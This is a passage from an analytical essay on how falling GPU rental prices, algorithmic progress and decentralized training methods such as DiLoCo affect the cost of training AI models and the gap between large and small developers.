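This number is based on a single capability score that combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). Within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, the models share the same methods and data but differ in the compute used to train them, so the differences in score show how much compute alone contributes. On average, the score rose by 0.168 each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the leading models, the score still rose by 0.297 per year after subtracting the contribution of extra compute. To gain 0.297 points from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or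 about six, times as much compute. This sixfold figure includes the effect of better data as well as better algorithms.

If the estimate is right, halving GPU rents saves as much on a training run as less than five months of algorithmic progress, and the fall from $8 to $2 per GPU-hour saved as much as about nine months. A model that costs $207 million to train today would cost about $35 million in a year at the same rent. With today's methods and half the rent, it would cost $104 million. Savings from better methods are also more likely to last, since rents can rise again, as they did in 2026.

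But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold per year using only the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, which they did not have the data to test.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes that assumption. Earlier research found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold gain.

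Their explanation is that the most important innovations save more compute in larger runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 1/8 of the compute of its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 to reach a higher level. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the results for large runs are extrapolations. But the results imply that some of the apparent yearly progress came from developers using more compute each year, and that a developer whose runs stay small gains less than the headline rate suggests.

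Patel and Han's experiments are consistent with this. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, their two gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold per year. At that rate, halving the rent is worth about 13 months of progress rather than five. They used only public methods and rather easy tests, and they warn that careful data selection probably matters less for large models. I would not apply their rate to a run a million times larger, but it gives small developers reason to doubt that they will get the full sixfold per year.

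The pace may also have changed since these studies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models by how badly each predicts code it has not seen. Since early 2026 this error has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The sixfold estimate may therefore now be too low for the leading companies, but this finding cannot replace it, because extra compute could have contributed as well as better methods.

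### What a halved rent saves

If rents halved, a developer would save half of what it spends on compute whose price can still change. As a share of its total costs, the saving is

½ × (compute as a share of total costs) × (share of that compute at current market prices)

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up roughly 57 percent of that. If every supplier of these halved its prices, Anthropic's operating costs would fall by about 28 percent.

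Anthropic's immediate saving would be smaller because its long contracts set minimum payments. Halving the price of only the $5.0 billion of compute it bought under short-term commitments that quarter would save $2.5 billion, or 14 percent of its costs. It would save on the rest only after the long contracts ended or it renegotiated them. OpenAI is in a similar position. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

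The final training run accounts for very little of these savings. Halving the rent on a $207 million run would save Anthropic about $104 million, or 0.6 percent of one quarter's costs. Most of the savings would come from running experiments and serving users more cheaply.

A newcomer with no old contracts would save a larger share. Suppose it trains one model with 10^25 FLOP on H100s at $2.95 an hour, and the final run uses between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of its R&D compute, as at the three companies above. Its R&D compute would cost between $92 million and $216 million, not counting the compute to serve users. Halving the rental price would save it $46 million to $108 million, of which only about $10 million would come from the final run. Its total costs would fall by a quarter if compute made up half of them, and by almost 38 percent if compute made up three-quarters.

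## Scattered GPUs and large connected clusters

A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs tens of thousands of GPUs working as one machine, but surplus capacity may come up for rent in groups of a few dozen or a few hundred servers at different sites. Ten thousand H100s at a hundred sites can perform as many operations per second as ten thousand in one building, but with ordinary training methods each site could only train its own small model, using about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. Newer methods can join the sites into a single run, but much less efficiently. By one rough estimate, the ten thousand GPUs would then do the work of about four thousand in a single cluster.

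### How GPUs divide the work

In each step of training, the GPUs process a batch of text and calculate the gradients, the numbers that determine how much to adjust each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.6 terabytes of memory to store the parameters, the gradients and the records used to calculate each adjustment. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so developers have to split the model across GPUs as well as the data.

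Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the main ways to do this. Large runs combine several of them.

| Method | What each GPU or group of GPUs handles | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients for all parameters, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers of the model | Intermediate results, each time a piece of the batch passes from one group of layers to the next |
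| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, within every layer |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's "experts", parts that each process only some of the text | Intermediate results, sent to the right expert and back |

The best combination depends mostly on the speed of the links between GPUs. GPUs inside one server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster can exchange tens of gigabytes per second. Developers keep tensor parallelism, which needs the most traffic, inside a server. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism because the H800's links within a server are slower than the H100's. Home internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousandth of what the links between servers carry. They also have delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, compared with a few microseconds inside a cluster.

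Suppose a developer trains copies of a 100-billion-parameter model at different sites and combines their gradients after every step. With 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, the gradients come to 200 GB. The usual procedure sends about twice that amount over each copy's link, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result:

time per exchange = 2 × 200 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ link speed

This takes 8 seconds over a 400-gigabit link and 53 minutes over a 1-gigabit internet connection. A real cluster takes less than 8 seconds, because each copy of the model is spread over many GPUs with their own links, and much of the exchange happens while the GPUs are still calculating.

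Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would train this model on about 17 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, the batch size DeepSeek used for V3, the run would take about 265,000 steps. On 3,250 H100s, each step would take 29 seconds and the whole run 90 days. Adding a 53-minute exchange to every step would lengthen the run to 27 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for a model of V3's size, assuming 32-bit gradients and home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, and gets 5,000 years.

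Even the fastest links limit the size of training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between and within chips will start to hold back runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 200 times the larger of the two runs used as examples here, so runs in data centers can still grow considerably.

### Failures and the people who fix them

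In ordinary training, every GPU must complete its share of a step before the next step can begin, so one broken GPU stops all the others. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from faults in the GPUs or their memory. At the same failure rate per GPU, the 32,500 H100s in a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would stop about every 90 minutes.

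Developers cope with failures by saving the model's state often, keeping spare servers ready and automating the restart. A team that took an hour to recover from each failure would lose more than a third of the computing time it paid for.

The largest AI developers have engineers for this work. SemiAnalysis reports that they lease clusters of about 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs, choose much of the networking and storage themselves, and often rent the bare machines so that they can tune the software. A newcomer would have to rely more on the provider, and providers vary in quality. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates GPU clouds on networking, storage, monitoring and support as well as on the chips.

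### Prices for small and large clusters

EconoTimes reports that in late November 2026, Musk said only deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper. He said rents for tightly connected clusters were rising, some of them significantly, and that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising too. In early December, he narrowed the cheaper group to clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that do not need high-speed networking. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) also quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who said that companies looking for at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even if they offered more than November prices.

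Both men have an interest in high prices, since Baker was an early investor in Nvidia and SpaceX depends heavily on renting out compute. Over the summer, SpaceX had also held talks about leasing capacity to Microsoft, the kind of customer that would want a large cluster, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

The public price indexes cannot confirm the split because they separate rents by chip and sometimes by contract length, but not by cluster size.

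The Information reported on unsold servers and unwanted startup leases. Most of that capacity probably reaches the market in small lots, which gives some support to the claim about small clusters.

The evidence about large clusters is mixed. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that Google agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, almost twice what a B200 cost on the open market at the time, though some of the difference may reflect newer chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis observed that AI labs had already taken most of the large clusters then coming into use and were renewing leases on older ones, so few came up for rent.

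But SpaceX is asking about a quarter below the market rate for the largest cluster known to be on offer, 50,000 H200s for early 2027. Larger clusters were also easy to find in the last glut. Cheah guesses that they outnumbered the teams looking for one.

Large clusters could stay scarce even while small ones are plentiful. If a large cluster loses its tenants, its owner can rent it out in pieces to small customers. But nobody can assemble a large cluster from servers in different buildings, so a glut of small clusters does much less for someone who needs a large one.

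A 10^25 FLOP training run could fall on either side of the split. It would need about 1,430 B200s for 90 days, well within Musk's limit of 5,000. But it would also need fast networking, and both Musk and Baker describe that market as tight.

### SpaceX's trouble with Colossus 1

SpaceX reportedly ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1, in Memphis, to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and those delays kept it from using the site for Grok. Constantin, relaying a Bloomberg report, also describes an aging network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations at Colossus 1, whereas SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

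Both problems come from the way GPUs share a training run. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to cross 10 miles of optical fiber, roughly ten times the usual delay inside a cluster, and the equipment at each end adds more. When chips are mixed, the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest one in every step unless engineers give the faster ones more of the work.

Anthropic, the site's tenant, had no need to connect it to SpaceX's other campuses. If Anthropic uses the site for inference, the mixture of chips also matters much less, because each server can answer different users at its own speed. The account of SpaceX's difficulties comes from a single news report, and even without them SpaceX had a good reason to give up the site, since the tenant was willing to pay more than a billion dollars a month.

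### Training with less communication

Some researchers are trying to make a single cluster unnecessary. Their best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. Then every site sends how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, use the average to update the shared model and continue training from there.

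The researchers found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In the example above, the sites would train for about four hours and then exchange data for 53 minutes. The run would take about 110 days instead of 27 years.

Later methods also shrink the amount of data in each exchange. Developers can use fewer bits for each number, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined both in *Covenant-72B*. From every block of 4,096 changes, each site sent only 64, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position in the block. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every change at 32 bits, a 146-fold reduction. Another variant, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model at different times, so the GPUs can keep training during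 the exchange.

Even with faster links, DiLoCo would train less efficiently than a single cluster, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and averaging them teaches the model less than keeping them synchronized. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run spread over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one in a single cluster. A run over a hundred sites would need about 2.5 times as much, so 10,000 GPUs scattered across them might be worth only about 4,000 connected ones. No one has tested this at anything like that scale, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger.

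DiLoCo also requires each site to have enough memory for the whole model, so home computers can train only small models this way. The startup Pluralis Research therefore uses pipeline parallelism over the internet in its Agora system, where each contributor holds only one group of layers and passes compressed results to whoever holds the next. Compression cuts traffic about 100-fold. Larger models suit this approach better because doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so GPUs spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

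### The largest decentralized runs

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest training run that independent participants have carried out over the internet so far. The table compares it with Pluralis's run and two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 by the company Prime Intellect and Consilience by Nous Research. The compute for each run is calculated from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

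| Run | Parameters | Compute | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s | GPUs computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants, most with 8 B200s | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of an H100 cluster's |

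Covenant-72B's participants spent 94.5 percent of their time training, stopping for only 70 seconds to exchange data after every 20 minutes. But each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in those 20 minutes, which implies that the B200s ran at roughly 24 percent of their top speed, compared with the 40 percent a good cluster achieves.

The finished Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a data center on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama 2 70B on some other tests. These results show that scattered participants can train a competent model, but they don't show whether scattering the training made the model worse. Training data has improved a great deal since Llama 2 came out in 2023, and better data could hide a loss from the training method. Earlier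 decentralized models did far worse. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as random guessing, and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent.

Covenant-72B was open to anyone, and at least 70 participants joined at some point. They were hardly hobbyists, since a server with eight B200s rents for about $76 an hour at late November 2026 prices. Because the organizers could not trust strangers, their software tested whether each contribution improved the model and rewarded useful ones through a blockchain.

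Pluralis-8B had much lower entry requirements, and contributors came and went throughout its 40 days. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The model still learned almost as well as one trained in a conventional cluster. But the network processed only about 170,000 tokens per second, the same as 22 H100s at 40 percent utilization. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 36 years.

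The method works better between large data centers with one owner. Google used its latest version of DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. The system also combined two generations of Google's chips without making the model worse, so it might have eased both of SpaceX's problems with Colossus 1.

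Training spread across sites also tolerates failures well, because a fault at one site does not stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, in which the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful training. Douillard puts that share at 27 percent for a conventional method under heavy failures.

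Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines how a developer could split a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Only a company with several huge data centers could attempt this, so the approach offers little to a newcomer renting leftover servers.

### How far pooling could go

As of December 2025, the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, according to Epoch AI. The gap is smaller for some leading models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, at most about 200 times as much as the decentralized Covenant-72B run.

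Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate, the gap is not obviously closing.

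Epoch AI expects further compression to make much larger runs possible over ordinary connections, and doubts instead that the organizers can gather enough GPUs. It uses two earlier networks as a guide:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.
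- Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Training on scattered GPUs would fall short of today's frontier, while training on large connected clusters would exceed most of it. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

A surplus of compute would make it easier to gather scattered GPUs, but it would also make ordinary clusters cheaper. By Epoch AI's estimate of the efficiency loss, a developer using eight sites would break even only if their GPUs cost about two-thirds as much per hour as those in a single cluster, or about 40 percent as much with a hundred sites. Even after SpaceX cut its prices, its small customers paid about as much per GPU-hour as Google pays for its 110,000 chips, so they got no such discount. Anyone able to rent a large cluster would do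 better to rent one. Pooling makes more sense for people who cannot get a cluster at any price, or whose own GPUs would otherwise sit idle.

### Work that suits scattered GPUs

Reinforcement learning tolerates slow connections much better than pretraining because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A machine with a copy of the model and a task can generate an attempt without waiting for other machines. It then sends back the attempt, which is usually tens of kilobytes of text, compared with the 200 GB of gradients that a pretraining step produced in the earlier example.

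The machines do need new copies of the model as it improves. Sending a 100-billion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes, but the machines can keep working with the old copy while they wait. Epoch AI notes that developers often use attempts from a version two to five steps out of date. In pretraining, however, the gradients from every copy go into the next update, so a late gradient either delays the other copies or goes unused.

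Prime Intellect demonstrated this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, for which more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used those attempts to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model, partly because the system learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones and so discarded groups of attempts with equal scores.

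If a developer spent half of a run's rent on reinforcement learning and the same ratio held, about 40 percent of the total rent could go to scattered GPUs. The updates would still need a cluster, though a smaller one. INTELLECT-2 also started from a model that someone else had pretrained, and Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor, in a centralized setting.

Scattered GPUs can also do other parts of a developer's work. Many experiments fit on a few servers, and generating artificial training data needs as little communication as generating attempts. Prime Intellect has already generated such data over the internet. Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute at the three companies with published figures, so cheap small clusters could considerably lower the cost of developing a model even if large clusters stayed expensive.

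## Whether cheaper compute narrows or widens the gap between developers

If GPU rents halved, every developer could rent twice as much compute with the same money. More of them could train a model as good as today's best, but the richest would be as far ahead as before. The gap would narrow if the richest developers cut their spending, paid more per GPU than their rivals, or ran out of uses for extra compute. It would widen if small developers lost their funding, and investors turned away from new model-building companies when rents fell in 2024.

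### From money to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to a better model into two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy *b* operations at the current price of hardware. The developer's algorithms then turn those operations into a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

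Here f_h is hardware price performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model's practical abilities, such as writing working code, depend on performance but may appear quite suddenly as performance improves.

For rented GPUs, the first step is just a division:

b = useful FLOP per GPU-hour × i ÷ rent per GPU-hour

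When the rental price of compute falls, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls in proportion, because training still takes the same number of operations. If the price halves, every developer with a budget between half the old cost and the full old cost can now afford to reach that level. This is the access effect. A developer that spends a fixed amount can buy more operations and train a better model, which is the performance effect. A price cut that reaches every developer therefore produces both effects.

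Pilz and colleagues wrote about lasting improvements in chips and algorithms, which together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A surplus changes only the price of the hardware, and the change can be fast but can also reverse. A fall in rent from $4 to $2 equals about two years of improvement in chips at the usual pace.

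### Three developers at half the rent

Suppose three developers can spend $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion renting H100s for a single training run. All three pay the same rate and reach 40 percent utilization. The table shows how many FLOP each could use.

| Rent and budgets | $10 million developer | $100 million developer | $1 billion developer | Richest's lead over the middle one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
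| $4 per GPU-hour | 3.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 10 times |
| $2, same budgets | 7.1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^26 | 10 times |
| $2, richest loses 80% of its budget | 7.1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 times |
| $2, the two smaller ones lose 80% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^26 | 50 times |
| $2, all three lose 80% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10 times |

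A model with a capability that requires 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $140 million to train at $4 per GPU-hour, so only the richest developer could afford it. At $2 per GPU-hour it would cost $70 million, and the middle developer could afford it too. By then the richest could train with 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP and might have found a new capability that nobody else could match.

The access effect helps only developers whose budgets are close enough to the old cost. Halving the rent would not let the middle developer afford 10^26 FLOP or the smallest afford 10^25.

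Whether the gap has changed depends on how one measures it. The richest developer's lead over the middle one doubles in operations, from 3.2 × 10^26 to 6.4 × 10^26, but the ratio between them stays at ten. If a test score rises by about the same amount each time compute doubles, as Ho and colleagues assumed when they estimated the rate of algorithmic progress, the richest developer's lead in points would also stay the same.

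If the richest developer loses 80 percent of its budget, it goes from having ten times the middle developer's compute to having twice as much. The lower rent doesn't affect this ratio, because developers that pay the same price have compute in proportion to their budgets. The gap narrows partly because the richest developer, which sets the frontier, trains a smaller model than it could when rent was $4.

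If the smaller developers instead lose 80 percent of their budgets, they can buy less compute at $2 than they could at $4. Any developer that loses more than half its budget is worse off after the rent halves.

Funding in late 2026 looks more secure than an 80 percent cut would imply, at least for the richest developers. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI is struggling to complete its current fundraising, even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. The lower target is still 200 times the middle developer's budget. Google can pay for training out of its other businesses, so an investment bust might only change which rich company leads.

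### The case that a surplus widens access

A surplus would let many more developers reach the frontier only if rents fell, sellers offered the lower rents to everyone, small developers could raise money, and the frontier did not advance beyond their reach in the meantime. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

GPU rents may not fall far. In September 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that GPU supply had "gone to zero", and the main price indexes were still fairly steady in early December. McKay suggests that startups may be reselling their servers because some companies rented too much while others went short, rather than because demand is weak. If so, resale would move GPUs to those who want them without making them cheap. That would still help a small developer that could find nothing to rent in the spring, but not one that cannot afford the going rate.

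Developers also pay different prices for compute. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large technology companies often give their own AI researchers free or discounted access to data centers. Pilz and colleagues add that Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and at lower cost than outside customers.

The price outside customers pay also depends on how much they rent. Going by the figures in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, SpaceX used to charge small Blackwell customers almost 40 percent more per GPU-hour than its largest ones. A developer with a tenth of a large customer's budget therefore got only a fourteenth of its compute, until SpaceX's November price cut raised that to a tenth. In this case a softer market narrowed the gap because it lowered prices only for small customers.

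The discount on SpaceX's 50,000 H200s would widen the gap. At $5 per GPU-hour, renting the whole cluster for 90 days would cost $540 million, which only the richest of the three developers could pay. SpaceX could divide the cluster among smaller tenants, but it might not offer them the same price.

Long reservations widen the gap by keeping many of the best clusters off the market, but they also narrow it by tying the leading developers to old prices. Suppose the price fell from $4 to $2 after the richest developer had committed half its budget at $4. Its compute would grow by half while everyone else's doubled, and its lead over the middle developer would shrink from 10 times to 7.5 times. Anthropic was in roughly this position in the third quarter of 2026, when about half of its compute spending was on short-term commitments.

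Newcomers would have this advantage only until the leaders' contracts ended, which could be sooner than planned. According to McKay, The Information suggested that new political restrictions on data centers might free Anthropic and OpenAI from part of their commitments. A growing number of Democrats in Congress want to limit where companies can build data centers, or to halt construction altogether. But a halt would reduce future supply, so newcomers might lose the low rents too.

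Small developers may struggle to raise money even if the surplus comes entirely from new supply. Cheap compute lowers their costs, but it also lowers their rivals' costs, which pushes down the price everyone can charge for AI. McKay cites measurements by Ramp and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, which suggest that total spending on AI has stalled because use has not grown enough to make up for falling prices. If so, investors have less reason to fund another model, even one that is cheap to train.

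Public funding depends less on what investors expect. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes two programs that pool publicly funded compute for broad access, the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC. A program with a fixed budget and no need to make a profit could benefit fully from lower prices if it bought or rented compute while they lasted.

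The amount of compute needed to train a frontier model has also tended to grow faster than its price fell. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times as much. A single halving of the rent is small by comparison. If the richest of the three developers doubled its budget when the rent halved, it would have four times as much compute as before, and its lead over the middle one would grow from ten times to 20. Cheaper compute might even encourage it to spend more, since each extra dollar would buy more performance.

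### Who takes the spare capacity

So far, some of the largest blocks of spare capacity have gone to developers that were already ahead. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which was behind it in AI development. McKay assumes that Anthropic got the excess capacity at a steep discount, though neither company has given a price per GPU. Udinmwen reports that SpaceX, meanwhile, has sidelined some of its own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine.

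An open market would tend to produce this result even without favoritism. A developer can bid up to the amount it expects to earn from a GPU-hour, and a company with millions of paying users expects to earn more than one that has none yet. Their budgets also differ greatly. When Anthropic's payments to SpaceX reach $3.1 billion a month, it will be paying about $100 million a day, which is the middle developer's whole budget.

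Parekh expects this pattern to continue, and says Anthropic and OpenAI will probably use any capacity that the new American limits on Chinese companies free up.

Anthropic's reported decision to give up 50,000 H200s is the best evidence for the other side, because a company that wanted every available GPU would have kept them. Musk, whose company depends on renting out compute, says that Anthropic wants more of it, and has since said that Google does too, according to IT之家.

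If the leading laboratories are only replacing old chips with new ones, smaller developers will get the older machines. This would benefit them if the machines were H100s, which are still the cheapest per operation. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, an H200 costs about 70 percent more than an H100 for the same amount of training.

When a laboratory buys up spare GPUs, it keeps the rental price from falling, although others can still rent at the market price. Small developers therefore get low rental prices only once the leading laboratories have as much compute as they want at those prices. Anthropic may be getting closer to that point, since expensive short-term compute contributed to its operating loss in the third quarter.

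When there is no surplus, smaller buyers can have trouble getting GPUs at all. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that lease capacity from cloud providers and resell it. As it became harder to lease enough for their customers, some started buying chips. Owning the chips protects these startups from the next shortage, but they will bear the loss if rental prices collapse.

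### Today's frontier and the frontier of the day

Cheaper compute helps a developer trying to match today's best model much more than one trying to match the best model that will exist when it finishes.

Suppose the richest of the three developers trains the world's best model with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP while the rent is $4. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. At that rate, the middle developer could match the model after about 15 months and the smallest after about 31. If the rent immediately fell to $2, those waits would shorten to about 11 and 26 months.

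The richest developer also benefits from lower rents and better methods. By the time the middle developer reaches the old frontier, the richest is again training with ten times as much compute, and the middle developer is still 15 months behind. The shorter wait to reach the old frontier matters to someone worried about a particular dangerous capability spreading, while the unchanged lag matters more to someone hoping for more competition among the leaders.

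These times also hold only if everyone learns the new methods at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer a year behind gets as much from $100 million as an up-to-date rival gets from $17 million. That disadvantage is larger than the benefit of halving the rent twice.

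The lag could still shrink if the leaders hit a performance ceiling, beyond which extra compute hardly makes a model more useful. The performance effect would then help them little, while the access effect would keep bringing others closer. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute can barely improve them. A ceiling can also be practical, as when an app only has to recognize a short list of voice commands and gains nothing from understanding rare words.

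Even with a ceiling on performance, developers may not end up equal. Pilz and colleagues note that the first company to reach it may keep its customers because switching is inconvenient. In fields such as trading and law, where success means beating an opponent, even a tiny advantage can be very valuable.

AI performance overall is not obviously near a ceiling. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's models have been improving faster at predicting code since early 2026. Ceilings on particular tasks are more plausible, but they may reduce the number of developers who train models at all, as good free models did in 2024.

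The frontier could also stall because investment stops. If the richest developer trained nothing new, the middle one would catch up in about 11 months at $2 per GPU-hour, assuming methods kept improving at the same rate. That assumption seems optimistic, because the leading companies find many of the new methods and would have less money for experiments. If methods stopped improving altogether, the middle developer could match the old frontier only if the rent fell to $0.40 per GPU-hour, and the price of a typical one-year H100 contract has never gone below about $1.70.

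### What has happened to small labs and academics

Over the long run, the gap has widened while compute became cheaper. Operations per dollar rose roughly thirtyfold over the 2010s, yet academic laboratories lost most of their share of the most compute-intensive models. Besiroglu and colleagues compared each model with others of its time, so their figures show which developers kept up with the frontier as it moved. By 2022, industry alone was training 81 percent of the most compute-intensive models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one.

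Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware described in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Groups with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other groups did. Academics could close a gap of that size with cheaper compute only if prices fell by 80 percent and industry bought nothing more.

More recent evidence comes from individual companies rather than a broad count and shows both effects. MiniMax and Z.ai developed their own models while GPUs were cheap to rent, and their yearly R&D compute cost about 3 and 4 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. A company with a budget in the low hundreds of millions could therefore still enter the field, although not on equal terms.

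Leading developers' spending grew much faster than prices fell. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute for R&D and serving in 2024, and Epoch AI's figures imply a compute budget of roughly $17 billion for 2025. Over about the same period, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell by only 15 percent, from about $2.00 to $1.70. OpenAI then planned to triple its spending in 2026, even as rental prices rose. A small developer with a constant budget would have fallen further behind in both years.

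Covenant-72B is an example of the access effect at a much smaller scale. Running the same number of operations as its training used would cost about $1 million on H100s at late-November prices. The model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. Independent developers reached that level more than two and a half years after Meta, and Llama 2 was already well behind GPT-4 at release. Part of the achievement came from better training data and methods rather than cheaper compute.

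Academics' ability to train frontier models seems not to have improved. A 2026 article by Garrido-Merchán assumes, without measuring it, that only a handful of firms and states have access to the clusters that train these models. Many academics have adapted by studying models that companies release. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

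A surplus could help this kind of research more than it helps academic attempts to train frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, had to extrapolate from tiny models when they studied algorithmic progress. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $1 million grant would pay for about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the Covenant-72B run used. That is less than one percent of a 10^26 FLOP run, but enough to test whether many findings from tiny models hold at a more realistic size.

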